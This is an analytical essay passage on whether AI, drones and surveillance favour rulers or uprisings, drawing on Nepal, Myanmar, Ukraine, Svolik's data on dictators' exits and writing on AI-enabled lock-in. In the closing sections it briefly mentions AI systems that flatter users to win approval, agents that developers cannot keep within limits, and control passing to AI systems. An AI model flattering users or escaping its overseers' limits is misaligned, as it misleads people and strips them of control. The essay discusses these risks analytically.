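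AI may help least with the main weakness of leaderless movements, which is that nobody can speak for them. When Nepal's interim prime minister invited well-known youth leaders to talks, other groups protested outside the venue, according to GIGA. A language model could have drafted a list of demands in minutes but couldn't have given anyone the authority to compromise on them.

### Drones in Myanmar

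Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and shot many of those who protested. Some of the survivors took up arms. They had no aircraft, so they turned commercial drones into weapons. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armed groups, joined by newer resistance fighters, launched an offensive in the north-east, using drones to attack army outposts. Many garrisons surrendered or fled. By August 2024 the rebels had taken the city of Lashio, which contained one of the army's regional headquarters.

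A small drone is a democratic weapon by Orwell's rule, since it is cheap, simple and easy to smuggle. But drones were only one reason for these victories. The alliance also had artillery and thousands of trained fighters, and China, angry about online-scam centres near its border, at first did little to stop the offensive.

Then, from 2024, the army acquired its own drones in large numbers, set up specialised units to fly them, and used jammers more, which block the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. It could combine its drones with jets, heavy artillery and tens of thousands of new conscripts. Meanwhile, China tightened its controls on drone exports and pressed the rebels to stop fighting. The rebels handed Lashio back in April 2025, and the army recaptured several other towns that year.

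Resistance groups still held large parts of the country at the start of 2026, and drones may have helped them survive. But their lead in drones lasted only a few years, and they depended on parts from another country that could restrict the supply.

Drones would probably help an unarmed uprising much less than they would help a rural insurgency, but armed campaigns have succeeded far less often than unarmed ones since 2010. Drones might also harm an unarmed uprising, for the same reasons that a violent fringe does. A drone attack would give wavering soldiers a reason to shoot, and it would frighten ordinary people away from protests.

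### What Ukraine suggests

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies use up drones. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month while Russian jamming was very effective. At that rate, a rebel group with 5,000 drones would run out in about two weeks. Few rebels fight on a front nearly as long as Ukraine's, so their losses would be lower, but they too would need a steady supply.

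Ukraine could replace its losses because it is a state, with factories, tax revenue, engineers who can work openly and allies who pay for weapons. Cheap drones have helped it resist a much larger country, which is encouraging for weak states but is weak evidence of what a public could do to its own government. Rebels would have to build or smuggle their drones while the police looked for the workshops.

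Drones that steer themselves to the target would make jamming less useful, which would take away one of the state's advantages. But if neither side could jam the other's drones, the number each side had would matter even more, and governments can usually buy more drones than rebels can.

### Who will have strong AI?

The public can already use very capable AI, but mostly on terms that companies set. According to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026 on an index that combines several tests of ability, and no model scored higher. People can use it only through Anthropic or its partners, which can refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reports Xiaomi's claim that month that its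 MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of two other downloadable models at 45 and 44.

A gap of about twelve points is hard to convert into months of progress or into an advantage in a confrontation between protesters and the state. It would make little difference in translating a leaflet but could matter a lot in hacking, where a slightly better model might find a flaw in a phone that the other side's model misses. Some of the strongest abilities are also not available to everyone. OpenAI restricts the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The restriction makes sense because criminals would want these abilities too, but a powerful government is more likely than a protest movement to get access.

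Downloadable models suit dissidents in some ways. Nobody can withdraw a copy that people already have, and activists who run one on their own computer don't have to show their plans to a company. But the largest models need expensive servers, so a small group may have to use a weaker one. All three models in Xiaomi's comparison come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing new ones if their government told them to.

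Even if both sides had the same model, the government would gain more power from it. Suppose that people in a country send 200 million messages a day and that one copy of the model can read one message per second. A government with enough computers to run 2,300 copies could read nearly every message. A movement that could run 50 copies could read only about 2% of them, and it wouldn't have access to them anyway, because the phone companies would share them only with the government. The government would also have camera footage, tax records, and police to act on what it learned.

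This comparison assumes a rich and competent government, and many governments aren't. In a poor country, a student with an ordinary subscription may have a better model than the interior ministry uses. Emigrants could also lend a movement computing power that its own government can't seize. These advantages might not last, because governments can buy finished surveillance systems from abroad.

### When AI helps challengers more

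AI helps a side most when it provides something that side lacked. A government already employs translators, lawyers and press officers, so software that does their work adds little to its power, but it could give twenty students with no money all three. Extra capacity for these tasks also soon stops helping, since a leaflet needs only one good translation into each language. Surveillance and drone warfare continue to benefit from greater scale, because every extra phone record might reveal another organiser and more drones are nearly always better. AI therefore helps challengers most when they are short of skills or staff, and rulers most when the contest is over data, computing power or weapons.

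Current AI helps challengers most against a government that knows little about its opponents, can't shut down the internet for long and has soldiers who already doubt it. Nepal's government in 2025 came close to fitting this description. It failed to predict the crowd, its social media ban was easy to evade and its security forces did not save it. In Iran in January 2026, the internet was down and the security forces stayed loyal, so better leaflets or planning would probably have changed little.

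The movement also has to be organized well enough to benefit from AI. One with trusted local groups could use a model to compare plans, translate instructions and keep track of supplies during a long strike. A crowd that gathered three days ago might only use it to produce more posts. Movements with trusted local groups are rarer than they used to be, and AI won't necessarily make them more common.

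If labour-replacing AI let a government run on machines, help in drawing a larger crowd would matter little. The challengers would need help gaining control of some of those machines, either by hacking them or by winning over the few people who could command them. Having weaker models and less computing power would hurt the challengers most when hacking.

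## If uprisings could not succeed, what would restrain rulers?

If uprisings could not succeed, rulers would still have to fear their colleagues, foreign armies and death, but these threats have protected the public only occasionally. Elections and courts protect it better, as long as enough people are willing to enforce them. AI that replaces human labour could weaken all of these restraints, and some writers think it could let a regime last for thousands of years.

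### How dictators have lost power

Most dictators who lose power unconstitutionally lose it to people they work with. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik studied dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, a group that excludes those who left through natural death, election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

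| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his total includes the removal of Nikita Khrushchev by his colleagues in 1964. Uprisings and public pressure together account for only about a fifth of the exits.

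The public probably matters more than that fraction suggests. Each leader's exit is recorded under a single cause, but insiders sometimes act because of a crowd, as Egypt's generals did in 2011. A regime can also outlast its leader, as in the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party ruled for another 27 years after Khrushchev fell. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) calculated that researchers who treat a change of leader as a change of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50%. Coups often replace only the leader, while crowds usually want the whole government gone, so uprisings may account for a larger share of fallen regimes than of fallen leaders.

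### Reform out of fear

The threat of revolt can influence a ruler even if people seldom revolt, because a ruler who takes the threat seriously may give way first. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that one more revolutionary event in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. If a country's chance of reform was otherwise 10%, that would make it about 16%.

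Countries that were ready for reform anyway might also have been more exposed to nearby revolutions. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, war, inequality and other possible causes. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result, and they consider that highly implausible. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

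*Conquered or Granted?*, which uses worldwide data, also concludes that elites gave poorer classes the vote in response to revolutionary threats. Women seem to have gained the vote for a different reason. Once parties were competing for working-class votes, some of them expected to benefit from letting women vote too. If so, fear of revolt led elites to extend the vote to poorer classes, and electoral competition then helped extend it to women.

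But frightened elites can also repress. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite extends the vote only if repression would cost it more than sharing power. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 5 a year forever, and the elite counts each year's cost at 90% of the previous year's. The total cost is then 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50. The elite extends the vote if repression costs 60, but represses if better machines cut that to 40, even though the public is just as angry and as likely to revolt. A recurring threat would make repression more expensive, because the elite would have to pay for it each time.

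AI could therefore end this kind of reform before it made uprisings hopeless. If uprisings did become hopeless, the elite wouldn't need to repress people, because people in the model revolt only when they think their chance of winning is high enough.

### Rivals inside the regime

Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to replace him. As long as that threat is credible, the dictator has to bargain with them. Some dictators gradually take so much power from their allies that the threat is no longer credible. Stalin began as first among equals, but after the purges of the 1930s he controlled the fate of every Soviet official.

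Svolik thinks few dictators reach Stalin's position, because each attempt to take more power risks a coup. Labour-replacing AI could make it much easier. A dictator needs allies to command the regiments and run the police, and those allies could turn against him. If machines did this work and obeyed only him, he could reach Stalin's position without years of purges. If several people each controlled some of the machines, they would still have to bargain with one another.

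A ruler's rivals mostly protect themselves. The English barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 were chiefly defending their own property and privileges, although later generations turned parts of it into rights for everyone. Occasionally the public gains sooner, as in Portugal, where officers overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974 and free elections followed a year later. More often, one strongman succeeds another. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of the 308 leaders (51%) who took power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5% of those who took office by regular means. A ruler who faces that risk has more reason to pay his generals well than to build schools.

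Popular revolt may matter most once a dictator has no rivals left. Svolik points out that such rulers usually fall for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qadhafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. If AI protected a ruler from both his colleagues and the public, only a foreign army or his own death could end his rule.

### When a ruler dies

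A ruler's death has sometimes brought great relief. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died in 1976, and Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died. The economist Bryan Caplan suggests in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary* that a regime's founders are often its worst rulers because revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers". People's prospects are therefore bleak until that generation has died. Later leaders rose by being good at office politics, and many of them want a quieter life.

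A ruler's death is an unreliable protection. People may have to wait decades for it, and the successor may be no better. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice without the country becoming free.

AI might delay a ruler's death if it speeds up medical research. A dying ruler normally can't bind his successor, because officials stop obeying him once he is dead. With AI, he could leave behind machines instructed to continue his policies and stop anyone who tried to change them. If he preferred a human heir, he could leave him an automated army that the heir wouldn't need to win over.

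### Elections and courts

Elections and courts are the only restraints here that people designed to protect the public. But when a leader refuses to leave office, someone has to force him out, and crowds have sometimes done so, as in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004. In Beissinger and Laczó's *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, Beissinger says that a revolutionary response by part of the American public was "fully conceivable" if the riot of 6 January 2021 had overturned the presidential election. So even where nobody has revolted for generations, the possibility of revolt may help keep elections honest.

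In December 2024, South Korea's parliament voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed President Yoon, credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines built to obey the president would have carried out those orders fully, though machines built to uphold the constitution might not have gone to the parliament at all.

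### Foreign powers

Foreign governments removed only 16 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's data, generally for their own reasons. Some foreign powers also keep dictators in place. Beissinger told Laczó that Russia and China now define themselves as anti-revolutionary powers. They give friendly autocracies investment, weapons and training, and they export the digital tools they developed to control dissent at home.

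Competition between countries has probably helped the public more than intervention has. A ruler who might have to fight his neighbours needs capable soldiers and a productive economy. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon had crushed its army. Beissinger gives a more recent example from Ukraine. Squabbling crippled the government that came out of the Orange Revolution, but after the revolution of 2014, Russia's seizure of Crimea and interference in the Donbas helped the new government unite and push through more significant reforms.

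Labour-replacing AI would weaken this pressure even if rivalry between states became fiercer, because a threatened ruler would gain more from a new robot factory than from educating or freeing his people. A foreign threat might even leave the public worse off if schools and hospitals had to compete with that factory for money.

### Companies that own the machines

A government that runs on a private company's AI depends on that company. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company wanted to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch also cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who says governments find such companies hard to control because the companies can move across borders, while enforcement agencies are scattered and short of money. Many governments also buy surveillance systems from these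 companies and would rather not discuss in public how the systems work.

Veitch argues that the law can't control an AI system that acts by itself, because the system is not a legal person and doesn't respond to punishment. He thinks this more basic problem affects dictatorships as much as democracies. This seems overstated, because a court can still fine the company that runs the system, jail its directors or order it to switch off the servers. Dictatorships can do this even more easily. Russia arrested its richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003 and kept him in prison for ten years. In 2020 China halted the enormous share sale of Jack Ma's company Ant days after he criticised the country's regulators.

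Both governments could do this because the police worked for them and not for the businessman. If the police were machines that a company had built and could switch off, the company might be able to refuse. It might use that power well, for instance by stopping a ruler from firing on a crowd, but it could also use it against an elected government that wanted to tax it. In a small example of a company limiting what a state can do, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request in 2022 to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not that decision was right, Ukrainian voters could not overrule it.

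So companies may replace one unaccountable ruler with two who have to bargain with each other, and the public would have a part in that bargaining only if one of them needed its support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could take over. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It also argues that agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before very advanced AI arrives. That is plausible, since whoever came out ahead would have little reason to sign one afterwards.

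### Could a regime last for a thousand years?

Lock-in is when nobody can dislodge a regime or a set of values for a very long time. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) treats it as a possible global catastrophe. In his summary for Econlib (2005), an economics website, he notes that Hitler's supposed thousand-year empire lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet and Chinese governments became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether totalitarian rule is bound to be short or whether the world was lucky.

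Caplan thinks the weak point of totalitarianism is succession. To last, a totalitarian state needs each new set of leaders to believe in it as fully as the last. It could try to raise them in isolation, but then it would fall behind freer countries in technology and wealth. If it lets them learn from those countries, some will lose their faith, as many Soviet officials had by the 1980s. Caplan therefore most fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and a movement towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compete with. In Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork, and he made the estimate long before current AI.

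Some dictatorships have lasted a long time without any such technology. Levitsky and Way (2022) find that autocracies born of violent social revolution are extraordinarily durable. The Soviet regime survived for 74 years, and the regimes in China, Cuba and Vietnam are all more than six decades old. But even these have changed a good deal since their founders' time, as Caplan's argument implies they would.

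Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in a 2022 essay, AGI and Lock-in, how AI could remove the need for human successors. People's beliefs drift between generations, but a computer can copy a file exactly and correct any errors. A regime could store a detailed record of its aims in many places and have AI systems pursue them. When something unforeseen happened, those systems could work out what the aims implied. The regime could compare their decisions with those of older copies, and restore the older copies if the newer ones had drifted. They argue that such a regime could last for millions of years if it had enough military power to defeat any challenger. They claim that this would be technically possible, but don't try to show that it is likely.

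Lock-in would require much more than an end to popular revolt. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, which gives it even odds of lasting about 34 years. If uprisings make up a fifth of that risk, as in Svolik's figures for leaders, removing them cuts the yearly risk to 1.6% and gives the regime even odds of lasting 43 years. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, so it would have to become almost immune to coups, failed successions and foreign defeat as well. The example is crude, because the risks aren't independent and a regime with no public to fear might also have fewer coups, but 1.6% is still far above 0.07%.

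### What could still bring such a regime down

Fear leads officials to hide failures from a dictator and critics to hide their opinions. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials falsely reported enormous harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI systems can also learn to tell users what they want to hear, because developers train them partly on people's approval. Bad information certainly makes for terrible government, but it is less certain to bring the government down, because mistakes are fatal to a regime only if somebody is in a position to exploit them. Mao was still in power when he died fifteen years after the famine.

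Delegation is a more serious problem, because a ruler can't personally supervise millions of machines and would have to trust some AI systems to supervise the others. As of late 2026, developers couldn't reliably keep their strongest agents within set limits, and a plan to preserve a regime's aims for a thousand years would leave almost no room for error. But if the ruler lost control of the AI systems, power would probably pass to them rather than to the public.

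The founders might also disagree about what to preserve. A small group that seized power together would have to write down its aims in far more detail than any constitution, and each member would have reason to suspect the others of tampering with the text. They could quarrel for years or go to war over it. Such conflict could prevent lock-in at the start, when people still gave the orders, but it would help less after one person had won or the group had agreed on a text.

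Finally, a rigid regime might lose to a more flexible one. The Soviet Union fell behind partly because it didn't let people experiment, publish and trade freely. If AI did the research, a state could perhaps keep up without free citizens, and Caplan's dilemma would disappear. A rival might still destroy such a state in a war, but the winner would not necessarily treat people any better, and if both sides had nuclear weapons, both might be afraid to attack.

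Holden Karnofsky wrote an influential series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the series' weakest points and calls his own case for it "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 essay is much more thorough, but its reasoning is still about machines that nobody has built. A regime that lasts for millions of years is remote speculation. One that lasts for a century because nobody inside the country can remove it requires far fewer assumptions, and the difference in duration would not matter to anyone who lived under it.

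### Would losing revolution be a loss?

Many revolutions have disappointed the people who made them. Beissinger told Laczó that after a successful urban civic revolution, people usually have more political freedom and a more accountable government than before. But both freedom and accountability tend to stay below the average for electoral democracies, and the freedoms on average erode over time. Corruption is one of the main reasons people give for joining, yet it ends up at almost the same level as before, and at practically the same level as in countries where a similar uprising failed. Beissinger also finds that inequality tends to get worse and that economic growth lags. It is hard to know how far the revolutions are to blame for the economic results, because a significant number of them began during an economic crisis.

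He thinks the methods that help these revolutions win also weaken the governments that follow. An uprising that needs a huge crowd within days has to accept everyone who dislikes the ruler, and the new government inherits their quarrels, along with the old officials and their corrupt arrangements. After the Orange Revolution, Viktor Yushchenko's allies fell out over property, and Viktor Yanukovych, whom they had kept out of the presidency in 2004, won the 2010 election.

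Social revolutions changed much more. According to Beissinger, they brought order and a high level of social equality, but also enormous losses of political freedom and more political killing. Taken with Levitsky and Way's findings, this means that revolution has produced some of the most durable dictatorships. A world without revolutions would have one fewer route to the kind of regime Caplan fears.

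These averages still understate what people would lose. Removing a moderately corrupt president may achieve little, but removing one who is killing large numbers of people could achieve a great deal, even if his successor steals just as much. But terror often prevents uprisings where people need them most. The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia through a revolution in 1975. Perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the population died in less than four years before the Vietnamese army, rather than an uprising, drove the regime out.

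More importantly, the results of actual revolutions leave out what people gained because a ruler feared one. Beissinger's data don't include European workers who got the vote without an uprising, or citizens whose president left office on time because he expected protests if he stayed. The vote also had material value. Aidt finds in *Democratization and the Size of Government* that wider suffrage in nineteenth-century Western Europe went with higher public spending per head, although the pattern differed a lot between countries.
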